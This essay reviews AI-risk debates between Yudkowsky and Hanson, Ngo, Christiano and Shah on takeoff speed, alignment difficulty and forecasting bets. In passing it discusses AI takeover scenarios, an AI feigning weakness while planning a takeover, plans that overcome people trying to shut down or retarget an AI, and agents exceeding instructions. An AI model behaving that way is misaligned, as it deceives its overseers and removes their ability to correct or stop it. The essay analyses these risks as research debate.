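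Hanson's approach has experimental support. People predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year, a method psychologists call the outside view, than if they picture this year's shopping in detail. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for tasks that closely resemble earlier ones. With AI, he said, everyone who tried it picked a different set of earlier cases. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson chose the rise of farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky saw no way to settle a dispute between two lists of precedents, though he could see how to test rival causal explanations against evidence.

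Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in 2012, saying that Hanson had "one true analogy", and Hanson replied that this was not his position. In "Foom Debate, Again", from February 2013, Hanson called past jumps in growth a useful but weak guide. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall rate had jumped only three times. He saw an AI's ability to redesign itself as one more factor, so he wanted a specific reason, in terms economists had already tested, to expect it to cause a jump. Yudkowsky's reason was that this factor would act on the minds that produce all the others. Hanson understood that claim but did not think it exempted AI from the base rate.

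One misreading was cleared up in a footnote. Yudkowsky thought that, for a given amount of computing power, running more minds would help less than running larger or faster ones, and that better-designed minds would help most. Hanson's growth model included only the gains from more minds, so Yudkowsky inferred that Hanson considered the other gains small. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model doesn't mean the modeler thinks it's negligible, and that nearly every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky accepted this but still thought the omission would predictably make Hanson's forecasts too low.

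Yudkowsky also reported a change of mind. He still expected a single AI to pull ahead, mainly because he expected the returns to be so large that a lead of a few days could become decisive. But chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code, as Hanson's argument about leaks would predict. Yudkowsky wrote that this evidence and Hanson's argument had moved him significantly toward finding a world of many AIs trading improvements "not completely unthinkable". He gave no probability, and the phrase suggests that he had started from a very low one. Even so, Hanson's argument clearly influenced him, though it needed support from what had happened in computer chess.

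The report also made some of Yudkowsky's expectations easier to check. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another ninety to reach the human level. But he was as vague as before about timing. He wrote that the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds", a range so wide that almost no observed speed could count against it.

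### AlphaGo Zero, scored twice

The later additions to the debate listed on its Alignment Forum page include Hanson's 2014 post *I Still Don't Get Foom* and Yudkowsky's 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Hanson was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and his title suggests he remained unconvinced.

AlphaGo Zero was a program for the board game Go, announced by Google's AI company DeepMind in October 2017. It was given the rules but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. He recalled that Hanson had considered accumulated knowledge more important than architecture, yet AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessors and played better without centuries of human knowledge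 about Go.

Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another impressive one. He had never denied that such tools exist. He was asking how many of them a machine would need to match people across the full range of tasks, and he thought one more success at one game was little evidence about that.

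Yudkowsky and Hanson judged AlphaGo Zero against different predictions. Yudkowsky tested Hanson's claim that content matters more than architecture. The result was surprising if that claim holds everywhere, so it should have made Hanson less confident in it, at least for games with fixed rules and a clear winner. Hanson tested Yudkowsky's claim that a handful of insights would be enough for a general mind. A superhuman Go program is about as likely whether the number needed is ten or ten thousand, so its Bayes factor for that claim is close to 1. Both calculations can be correct. Neither tested what the two had been arguing about in 2008, since AlphaGo Zero improved its play without redesigning its own learning method and gave DeepMind no lead outside a few games.

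Both sides can also count large language models as evidence for their views. In 2021 Yudkowsky said the models had shown reality to be even further from Hanson's view than his own position was. A fairly simple, general design had turned out to do many things, which is roughly what someone who believed in the importance of architecture would hope to see. But these models get their abilities from enormous amounts of human writing and computing, which fits Hanson's 2011 claim that future superintelligences would owe their breadth mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". Yudkowsky could claim the reliance on human writing as support too, because he had said at Jane Street that an AI could simply download such content from the internet. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), written after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson still thought a sudden takeover by one self-improving system unlikely,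 because it required too many unlikely things to happen together.

### What faster AI research would test

The 2008 dispute combined a claim about speed with a claim about concentration, and AI systems that do AI research bear on the two differently. The claim about speed depends on whether the gains compound. Suppose each improvement an AI makes leads to another one 90% as large. The improvements then add up to only ten times the first, however quickly they arrive. If each is 110% as large as the last, the total keeps growing until something outside the process stops it. A laboratory that reports how much of its research AI now does, or how many more experiments its staff can run, has measured a benefit from AI at one moment. To estimate *k*, the size of each improvement relative to the last, it would also need to show how much that benefit contributes to the next round of improvement, separately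 from new chips, extra staff and ideas borrowed from competitors.

Much of Hanson's position would survive even a clear finding that the gains compound. He said at Jane Street that the world economy might well grow much faster as machines took over more of its thinking, provided that "the entire world economy" was sharing the improvements. Under the conditional that he and Yudkowsky both accepted that evening, faster progress would count somewhat against him. It would count heavily against him if a leading project's advantage kept widening as its AI did more of the research, while its rivals could neither copy nor buy the results. If the leaders stayed within months of one another while AI research accelerated, Yudkowsky would have been right that AI speeds up its own improvement, and Hanson would have been right that the improvements spread to rivals.

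## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo on alignment difficulty, 2021

On September 5, 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo met on the chat service Discord to discuss why Yudkowsky thought aligning AI would be so hard. Yudkowsky said the question was important and ought to be resolved, "which we can hopefully fully do today". They talked for about three hours, returned on September 8 and 14, and finished on October 4. Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moderated, and a few other researchers watched and sometimes commented. After the first two sessions, Ngo wrote summaries of both positions, and Yudkowsky corrected them phrase by phrase. MIRI began publishing the logs that November and describes them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The summaries and corrections show more directly than the 2008 posts what each man had taken in from the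 other.

### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI seems very difficult. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected that by the time such an AI was possible, AIs would be doing most of the work, including alignment research.

Yudkowsky thought that once dangerous AI became possible, a few groups would be the only ones to have it for three months to two years. In that time, one of them would have to carry out a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was building self-replicating machines of molecular size to melt every GPU, the type of chip used to run AI. He said the example was meant only to illustrate how much power such an act requires and was not his real plan.

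Ngo proposed a different pivotal act: using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky considered this even more dangerous than designing tiny machines, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo answered that these were intellectual problems, and solving them seemed safer to him than achieving outcomes in the world. He thought people might build AIs that understood the world much better than we do but were much less "agentic", meaning they had no large-scale motivations or couldn't pursue them for long.

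Yudkowsky replied that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because nearly everything it learns about one applies to the other. He thought that hard intellectual work and taking over the world overlap in the same way, because both depend on what he called consequentialism. He meant solving problems by searching through possible actions for ones that lead to a high-scoring outcome, not the ethical theory that an act's consequences make it right or wrong. A cat does a little of this when it catches a mouse. By "deep problem-solving patterns" he meant general methods that work across many such problems. Training tends to find them, he argued, because one method that handles a hundred subproblems is easier to find than a hundred separate methods.

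Yudkowsky claimed that the first methods people find will not separate the skills, and that there will be too little time to find better ones. He did not claim that separating them was impossible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, you could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5.

Ngo expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could far surpass human mathematicians without having any goals about the real world. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks although it was not very agentic. He granted that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's views over Hanson's, but thought it was evidence against Yudkowsky in this debate. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had learned to reason only after training on tasks in complex environments.

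Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was a mass of memorized shallow patterns, put together very differently from a human mind. He suspected that making such models larger would not be enough to produce a general intelligence, because they were not agentic. On this view, GPT-3 couldn't be an example of deep thought without goals, because it wasn't thinking deeply. That answer is consistent, but it requires a way to tell deep patterns from shallow ones. Yudkowsky suggested giving a system a problem slightly unlike its training data and watching it fail. He would have liked to say that a model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle with those sides. But he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's program-writing model, had already shown that the two tasks were very close.

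Ngo also gave reasons to doubt that humans are a good guide to AI. Genes carry very little of what our ancestors knew, so each of us has to learn it again, and we evolved by surviving in a dangerous world rather than by solving math problems. Neither is true of an AI in training. Yudkowsky agreed, and later that day he cited the point about genes himself as a reason humans generalize so well, but he did not change his conclusion.

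Yudkowsky and Ngo were closer on mathematics than the comparison with cars suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that if proving one theorem slightly beyond human reach would save the world, a wide but shallow mind might be able to do it, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that consisted of a proof. Science worried him more, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments.

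### An explanation Yudkowsky could not give

A little over an hour into the first session, Ngo suggested looking at what the skills have in common. Yudkowsky said he'd had little luck explaining that to Ngo or anyone else. He said he could barely get some people to see why scientists should use likelihoods instead of *p*-values, and that what the skills have in common was one of the harder things that "defeat my abilities as an explainer".

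Yudkowsky argued that someone who doesn't know what it takes to prove a theorem will underestimate how much theorem proving has in common with other skills. By this reasoning, Ngo could conclude that his estimate of the overlap was too low, even without knowing any details.

The logic is sound up to a point. If you expect that learning more would raise your estimate, you should raise it now. But you need a reason to expect that, and Yudkowsky's main one was that he had learned more and reached this conclusion. In effect, he was asking Ngo to take his word that a good explanation existed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Ngo would put the chance that the skills come together at 90% if Yudkowsky's insight was real and at 20% if it wasn't. His estimate should then be 55% if he thinks the insight is 50% likely to be real, and 27% if he thinks it is 10% likely. His estimate therefore depends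 mostly on how far he trusts Yudkowsky's judgment on a question where other experienced researchers disagreed with him.

Ngo reasonably replied that people who don't know how different abilities work will also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any mind that could see could also hear. Ignorance can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, and one would need the missing details to know which effect is stronger.

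Yudkowsky tried again on September 8, with a story the physicist Richard Feynman told about teaching in Brazil. Feynman's students had learned that light becomes polarized when it reflects from "a medium with an index", but they didn't realize this applied to sunlight on water until he told them to look at the water. Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about consequentialism were in a similar position and needed homework exercises, but he had not worked out which ones. He recalled that he had not understood the general idea from human intelligence and evolution alone, and had needed a third example, which came from an unpublished story he had written about a time machine.

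Some theories of why understanding is hard to put into words would predict this trouble, but Yudkowsky was also holding things back. He did not want to speculate in print about clever ways to build general AI. When Ngo later wrote that Yudkowsky was extrapolating without a detailed model of how minds work, Yudkowsky replied that he had one, but that the world wouldn't benefit if he won debates by correctly listing what GPT-3 lacked. Ngo apologized for the wrong inference and asked how they could get any further without such details. A listener in Ngo's position can't check an explanation whether it is secret or impossible to put into words, so the effect on him is the same.

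### How much Ngo understood

Yudkowsky twice asked Ngo to predict his arguments. On September 5, he asked why science would be trickier than theorem-proving. Ngo suggested that humans would have to judge the results and that science requires a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted both reasons, reworded the second, and added that science requires planning experiments.

Ngo did less well on September 8. He had asked why a system couldn't produce plans the way the visual cortex recognizes objects, without pursuing anything. Asked to guess Yudkowsky's answer, he gave a standard worry about AI training, that an AI trained on people's ratings of its plans may learn to write plans that get high ratings instead of good plans. But Yudkowsky's answer would apply even if the AI did exactly what people asked. He thought the danger came from the work people want done, whatever sort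 of machine does it. A plan is a path to some outcome, so in his view asking for a planning system that isn't consequentialist was like asking for "nonwet water".

They then made some progress. Ngo distinguished an AI that describes how someone could reach a goal from one that acts to reach it. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real and might make the first kind somewhat safer. But he pointed out that if you gave the describing AI our situation and carried out its plans, you would have the dangerous version without changing anything inside it. Ngo then asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that even 1% would be lethal in a system able to design molecular machines.

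Soares, who had worried that they were talking past each other, asked Ngo to paraphrase Yudkowsky's argument and was reassured by the result. In his notes on September 12, he compared a plan powerful enough to save the world to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, correcting for fog and mirrors along the way. People who try to switch the AI off are like fog, and people who try to change its goal are like mirrors, so we'd be asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except us. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy. Soares guessed that Ngo understood the argument, and perhaps accepted it, but thought that AIs whose plans were less like lasers could save the world. If so, they still disagreed about how powerful a plan had to be to save the world. Ngo claimed only to have a much better outline of Yudkowsky's view, "if not the actual details and texture".

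Yudkowsky gave less evidence of understanding Ngo than Ngo did of understanding him. When Ngo asked for a summary of his own position, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he could give one that wasn't a straw man. He couldn't see why Ngo thought they could learn much from theorem-proving about AIs that do alignment research.

In the comments on the published log, one reader wrote that the argument against running such an AI safely "still isn't reaching me". The reader reasoned that if we reward an AI for competent answers, its competence will extend to questions we can't follow, and asked why alignment shouldn't extend too. Another commenter replied that training on almost any complicated reward produces competence, but very few rewards produce alignment. The reader then offered new examples: once humans gained enough control over their surroundings, they stopped serving the ends evolution had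 shaped them for, and powerful people often abandon the values their society taught them. Unable to find natural counterexamples, the reader moved toward the pessimistic view. Applying the explanation to new cases is good evidence that the reader understood it. But the explanation was about what AIs learn from rewards, and it could persuade someone who still didn't see what theorem-proving has in common with taking over the world.

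### No "main" argument

In his preface to the published log, Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything his "main" idea or "key" point, and to say only that he had made a certain reply in a certain conversation. He explained that everyone gets stuck in a different place, so what he argues for depends on the listener. He talked about self-improvement in 2008 because Hanson doubted it, and about consequentialism in 2021 because Ngo doubted that.

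Ngo's summary had called consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping, and Yudkowsky had already changed this to "a concept". He suggested, by his own account uncharitably, that people exaggerate how much he cares about an idea because this makes him look obsessed and spares them from asking whether they are the ones who are stuck. Ngo answered that he had emphasized consequentialism because it kept coming up, and asked what role it did play if it wasn't central.

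The request makes it hard to find out what would change Yudkowsky's own mind, though it is fair as a rule for accurate quotation, and cruxes do differ from person to person. He remarked that eliminating five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. Someone in Ngo's place who refutes an argument can't tell how much of the case rested on it. Hanson had much the same difficulty when he asked for the core argument in 2008.

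### What a deep theory should predict

Ngo ended the second conversation with the criticism that Yudkowsky had put too much trust in one high-level abstraction, recursive self-improvement, in 2008 and was now doing the same with consequentialism. Soares proposed starting the next conversation with this criticism. On September 14 Yudkowsky conceded part of it. AI had become much more capable without any self-improvement, simply because developers used far more computing power, and he had missed that possibility. He blamed himself for concentrating on the most interesting route to rapid progress and on the audience that was agreeing with Hanson. But he thought his argument still held for the smarter systems it had been about.

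They then spent much of the session on expected utility. In this theory, an agent considers each action, multiplies how much it wants each possible outcome by how likely the action is to produce it, and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. An agent that does otherwise can make itself worse off. Yudkowsky's example was someone who trades five apples for something, trades that for two oranges, and trades the oranges for four apples. He argued that training that removes this kind of waste leaves a mind whose parts all work toward the same ends, and that this is what makes it powerful.

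Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He said that deep theories usually explain things they weren't devised for, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky named the Apollo program, in which creatures that evolution had shaped to run around the savanna went to the moon. He added that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them from making money, they look for a way around it. Ngo objected that everyone knew these things already, and that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits old data. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection and humans were the only two examples of general optimization available, and that anyone who refused to reason from them would end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

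Both had a point, but Yudkowsky's examples give little support to the claim they were debating, that an AI superb at science must also be superb at seizing power. People would want some things more than others whether or not that claim is true, so the observation has a Bayes factor close to 1 for it, however well it fits expected utility theory. Humans also depart from the theory, as Ngo had pointed out the week before, and their goals and styles of reasoning vary a great deal between cultures.

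Yudkowsky made a stronger point when he questioned Ngo's consistency. Ngo had asked him for his biggest disagreements with *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano's essay arguing for gradual progress, and Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had demanded advance predictions from that essay too. He suspected that people apply such standards selectively. Earlier, Soares had suggested that each man paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would find this hard because "epistemic helplessness" was painful to type out, and they moved on without trying.

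### Ngo's own case

Ngo had spent most of the sessions asking questions, so on September 25 he circulated his own written case. He first noted that programs had mastered chess, Go, the video game *StarCraft* and the prediction of protein structures while being far less general than people had expected they would need to be. He thought this pattern would continue until AIs were better than people at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

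Ngo saw no sharp line between memorizing patterns and general intelligence. To memorize more and more patterns, a system has to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. He thought the success of language models supported this view, but admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before they appeared.

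Much of the document was about chimpanzees, an example both sides had already used in 2008. Ngo attributed our lead over them to bigger brains, to small changes in attention and motivation that make human infants good at learning from others, and to growing up in a rich culture. He thought none of these required a new kind of thinking. AIs learn from human culture from the beginning, so he did not expect them to make a similar leap later. This account also led him to the unusual prediction that an AI trained only to answer questions would find it about as hard to act effectively in the world as chimpanzees would find it to learn science, because neither had been trained for the task.

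Beth Barnes, a researcher who commented on the document, doubted the analogy. She thought it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it share more subtasks than science and life among chimpanzees do. The analogy is probably the weakest point in Ngo's case, because a good answer to "how could I persuade this official?" already contains most of what someone would need to persuade him. Yudkowsky made a different objection, asking which restricted set of questions could save the world without requiring a dangerous mind to answer them.

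Ngo expected most of the danger to come from AIs that developers trained to achieve long-term goals in rich environments. He thought these were a long way off, because feedback on long-term results is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to build. He was less worried about AIs rewarded for doing well on limited tasks. Yudkowsky agreed that there were still years to go, but he disagreed that the difficulty of building environments would slow progress, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

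### What changed their minds

At the end of the September 14 session, Ngo said he hadn't changed his mind much. He expected to shift after thinking it over, but probably not most of the way toward Yudkowsky's position. By September 25 he thought the risk from AI was higher than he had believed, though he called his views unsettled and gave no figure. The change was in his view of governments; he had found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected.

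They had spent much less time on how governments would respond to AI. On September 14 they discussed what the COVID-19 pandemic showed about governments. Yudkowsky took American regulators' ban on hospitals using their own tests as a sign that governments would also respond to AI with unpredictable incompetence. Ngo answered that the same ban could suggest that governments will restrict a new technology at enormous cost to avoid even a small risk of great harm, though he wasn't predicting this. He also asked how anyone could have forecast the severe lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't. In his written case, Ngo ranked some historical efforts by how much competent power governments had applied, from the ban on chemical weapons up to the Second World War. He guessed that enforcing a ban on highly autonomous AIs would take the United States and China about as much as the fight against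 climate change. He expected AI risk to get about as much as the fight against COVID-19, which he had ranked lower. Ngo therefore moved toward Yudkowsky's conclusion largely through his own calculation.

Yudkowsky also changed his view on a narrower point. He had said that stopping every country except the United States and China from leading in AI would require threats of force against allies. Carl Shulman, who had joined in the 2008 debate, pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single global supply chain, a fact Yudkowsky could check in the news. Less than ten days later, on October 4, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "updated somewhat" and that control over AI chips might take an effort on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. He remained as pessimistic as before on the larger question. He had declined to publish a probability that some unexpected development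 would save us, but when Ngo asked whether it was more or less than 10%, he said less.

Ngo and Yudkowsky's last session, on October 4, returned to what MIRI summarizes as "shallow cognition" versus "deep generality", and to the mental abilities a pivotal act requires. The following January, Rohin Shah summarized the debate in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). He introduced Yudkowsky's reasoning as "his argument in this dialogue", which was close to the form Yudkowsky had asked for. Ngo discussed the conversations again in March, in an interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He also offered to take readers' questions in the closing discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. In an earlier exchange with readers who doubted his point about genes, Ngo had said he would be wrong if it turned out that genes carry so little knowledge mainly because carrying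 more would not be very useful.

### What later language models can settle

In the first session, Ngo had based his optimism on GPT-3's ability to reason without having practiced tasks in complex environments. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 also start by learning to predict text, but developers then reward them for solving math and programming problems and for completing longer tasks with tools such as a web browser. Much of the large improvement in their reasoning comes from this practice, which resembles the limited tasks in Ngo's written case. That weakens the support he drew from GPT-3.

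Both Yudkowsky and Ngo expected AI to succeed in mathematics, so such success does little to show whose view is right. Yudkowsky commented on Ngo's document that he would be fine with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before the world ended. He would be much more alarmed by an AI that could design molecular machines.

Recent models can also work through long programming jobs with little supervision, so they have become both more capable and more agentic, as Yudkowsky would expect. But developers deliberately trained for both, so this doesn't show whether one leads to the other. A better test would be to train a model only on proofs and factual questions, then measure how much more training it needed to pursue a practical goal for days despite obstacles. Yudkowsky's argument suggests it would need little, and Ngo's comparison with chimpanzees suggests it would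 need a lot. When agents exceed their instructions to finish a job, that is some evidence that goal pursuit is hard to confine, and it is stronger evidence if their training didn't reward finishing by any means.

Yudkowsky's view also allows for years of useful and fairly harmless AI, as long as the systems remain shallow. He was most specific in a comment added in November 2021, before publication. He wrote that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" if AIs able to increase world output dramatically were around for five years and people were really using them for that.

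## Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, 2021

Christiano joined the conversations on September 14, 2021, the day of Ngo's third session, and Shah took part in the last one in November. Both already knew Yudkowsky's arguments well. Christiano worked on alignment full-time, and his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* had revived Hanson's case for gradual change and added new arguments. Shah edited the Alignment Newsletter, which summarized research in the field. A commentator in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* later said both had definitely grappled with the strongest arguments for pessimism. They still put the chance of doom far below the 90% or more that MIRI's leaders gave, and unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain that gap.

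### Smooth growth or a sudden jump

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to world-changing. In 2018, Christiano had offered a testable prediction that world output would double within some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, though he stressed that it makes AI matter sooner, because weaker systems would transform the economy before a superintelligence existed. Yudkowsky called this description disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from the present.

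Christiano reasoned from how technology usually develops. When something is obviously valuable, many people work on it, and most progress then comes in small steps. If a team can build something this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse version last year. He thought this held for self-improvement too, so an AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before one that is great at it.

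Yudkowsky argued from the view that intelligence has a central mechanism that starts working only when enough pieces are in place. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he compared it to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse version before it, and to the Wright brothers' airplane, which was the first to fly at all. He also thought economic figures might not reflect even a smooth rise in ability, because regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads until the world ended, and an AI planning a takeover could pretend to be weaker than it was.

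A reader of the logs pointed out that Christiano's rule depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. After any sudden breakthrough, a defender of the rule could say that few people had been working on the winning technique, even if AI in general was crowded. Christiano replied that the same was true of solar panels, rockets and computer chips, yet abrupt jumps accounted for little of the progress in technology. He argued that new approaches usually start out worse than old ones, and that in big fields investors notice them before they catch up. He granted that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, where one can give excellent reasons to expect a jump, but he was waiting for equally good reasons for AI.

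He was also less sure of a gradual takeoff than his role in the debate suggests. In the same comments, he gave about a 30% chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and a 10–20% chance to something like the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky expected.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to finding the crux of their disagreement on November 4, while discussing cheetahs. Yudkowsky imagined an investor in the distant past who wanted the fastest animal. The investor would have kept paying for better muscles and tendons, because human intelligence didn't make anyone faster than a cheetah until humans already dominated the planet. AI on the path to general intelligence might likewise earn too little to attract much money until just before it became dangerous. Christiano restated the analogy one step at a time, and Yudkowsky approved each step. Christiano then objected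 that investors will also ask whether an AI can help engineers *design* better robots, and that nothing in the cheetah story corresponds to this. He expected AI to be speeding up research years before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that by the time AI could replace the designers, the world would be "about to end or has already ended".

Christiano evidently understood the analogy, since he could point to the step he rejected. Yudkowsky had more trouble understanding Christiano's view. He said that the success of small software companies against big ones between 1980 and 2000 refuted every version of it he could construct. Christiano answered that he had mostly given up on explaining his view and would rather make predictions.

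### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky asked whether he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English in 2024 and talk with them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was that the translator would be about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing at full speed. Yudkowsky also thought good translation was within reach, so they had nothing to bet on. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have fully self-driving cars in 2024. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know whether his questions made sense.

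Yudkowsky named some events that he thought fit Christiano's view of the future better than his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI. Christiano didn't expect those either. They did disagree about whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ended, but Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

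Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find predictions to bet on, partly because both expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary. Christiano was confident only about crowded fields with a lot of money at stake, so a surprise in a small field was only weak evidence against his view. Yudkowsky thought the future was mostly unpredictable, and that even progress that comes in sudden jumps looks slow nearly all the time. He expected Christiano's view to gain a little credibility in most weeks, and his own to win back more once every year or two.

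Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Christiano gives a field a 10% chance of a jump in any year and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. A quiet year, one without a jump, favors Christiano by a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A jump favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, and about six quiet years would cancel it out. Two people can hold very different theories and still need many such bets to learn which theory is better.

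On November 3, Yudkowsky thought he had found a jump in AI progress. A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's program MuZero had trained on 200 million. If the claim was true, he wrote, it looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" at the frontier of AI. But MuZero had reached higher scores, so the ratio of 2,000 exaggerated the gain. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, estimated that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames to match EfficientZero. Christiano made a rough guess that results on this problem had improved by factors of four and two in the two previous years, so another factor of four was no great surprise. He added that few people were working on the problem.

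The argument went on anyway, and moved to whether DeepMind had cared about this kind of learning. Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who was following the debate, asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn the claim when he saw the estimate. Yudkowsky agreed that the conversation should have paused there. By late November, DeepMind had published similar results, and it seemed to have paid little attention to the measure on which EfficientZero had done well. Yudkowsky wrote to Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", and partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news. He probably found this easier to concede than most things in the debate because it depended on a number that an outsider could estimate. Both said it was one point to be weighed alongside many others.

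### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded one forecast on which they differed, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for high-school students. In November 2021 a reader mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled this to "at least 16%". Christiano started at 4%, then went up to 8% after he looked through ten past contests and found that four correct answers had been enough for gold more often than he remembered.

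In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They were betting on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold under the usual time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated Yudkowsky's estimate as exactly 16%.

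A gold medal was therefore twice as likely by Yudkowsky's estimate as by Christiano's, so a gold would have favored Yudkowsky by a Bayes factor of 2. No gold would have favored Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold, or to 52% for Christiano without one. One reader thought even this was too much, because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

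He also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Yet he described the forecast as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Investment in theorem proving had been low and there was almost no trend to extend, so a surprise would be only weak evidence against his view of crowded fields. These statements are in tension, since that view implied a hard takeoff was unlikely.

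In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. Each company's system solved five of the six problems and missed the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. A public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. He had earlier tried to clear up confusion, recorded in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, but the July results met both deadlines.

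Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but the result gives his theory of intelligence little support. He had reached 16% by doubling someone else's estimate. The prediction market had traded between 40% and 58% in its early days, far above both men's forecasts, while forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave low odds, as Christiano had. One reader believed most deep learning researchers would have given odds above 16%, and Christiano was uneasy that the bet didn't test a more unusual prediction of Yudkowsky's. The route to gold also fit Christiano's general picture in one respect, because a slightly worse system came first. Google DeepMind had announced a silver-level result in July 2024. After the market resolved, a reader said they had lost track of which worldviews had produced the disagreement.

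### Shah's summary and Yudkowsky's corrections

On November 6, Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft summary of their debate for his newsletter. He restated Yudkowsky's argument that plans powerful enough for a pivotal act come most easily from a system that searches for ways around obstacles, and that training selects for that ability without determining what the plans are for.

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* includes both the draft and the corrections. Besides making his usual objection to the phrase "main argument", Yudkowsky rejected the statement that catastrophe follows "unless we find a way to constrain the goals". He didn't think in those terms, and he didn't want to rule out other kinds of solution. Shah had also written that Yudkowsky found it plausible but unlikely that limited AI systems could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky said it was not plausible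 at all. Shah pointed out that he had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called this one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles". Ngo also corrected the draft, saying that he had not meant only narrow systems and that he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems to do things that could destroy the world.

Yudkowsky left the step about planning as Shah had written it, which suggests that Shah had understood it. Shah said he was in "violent agreement" that this kind of reasoning is a major danger and that people will build AIs that use it. He was more optimistic for three other reasons: imperfect safety measures might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act, the AI might turn out to have good enough goals without much effort, and people would coordinate to avoid some of the worst risks. He said he held the first view because he expected AI's shallow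 rules of thumb to deepen gradually, whereas Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. This disagreement was close to the one with Christiano over takeoff.

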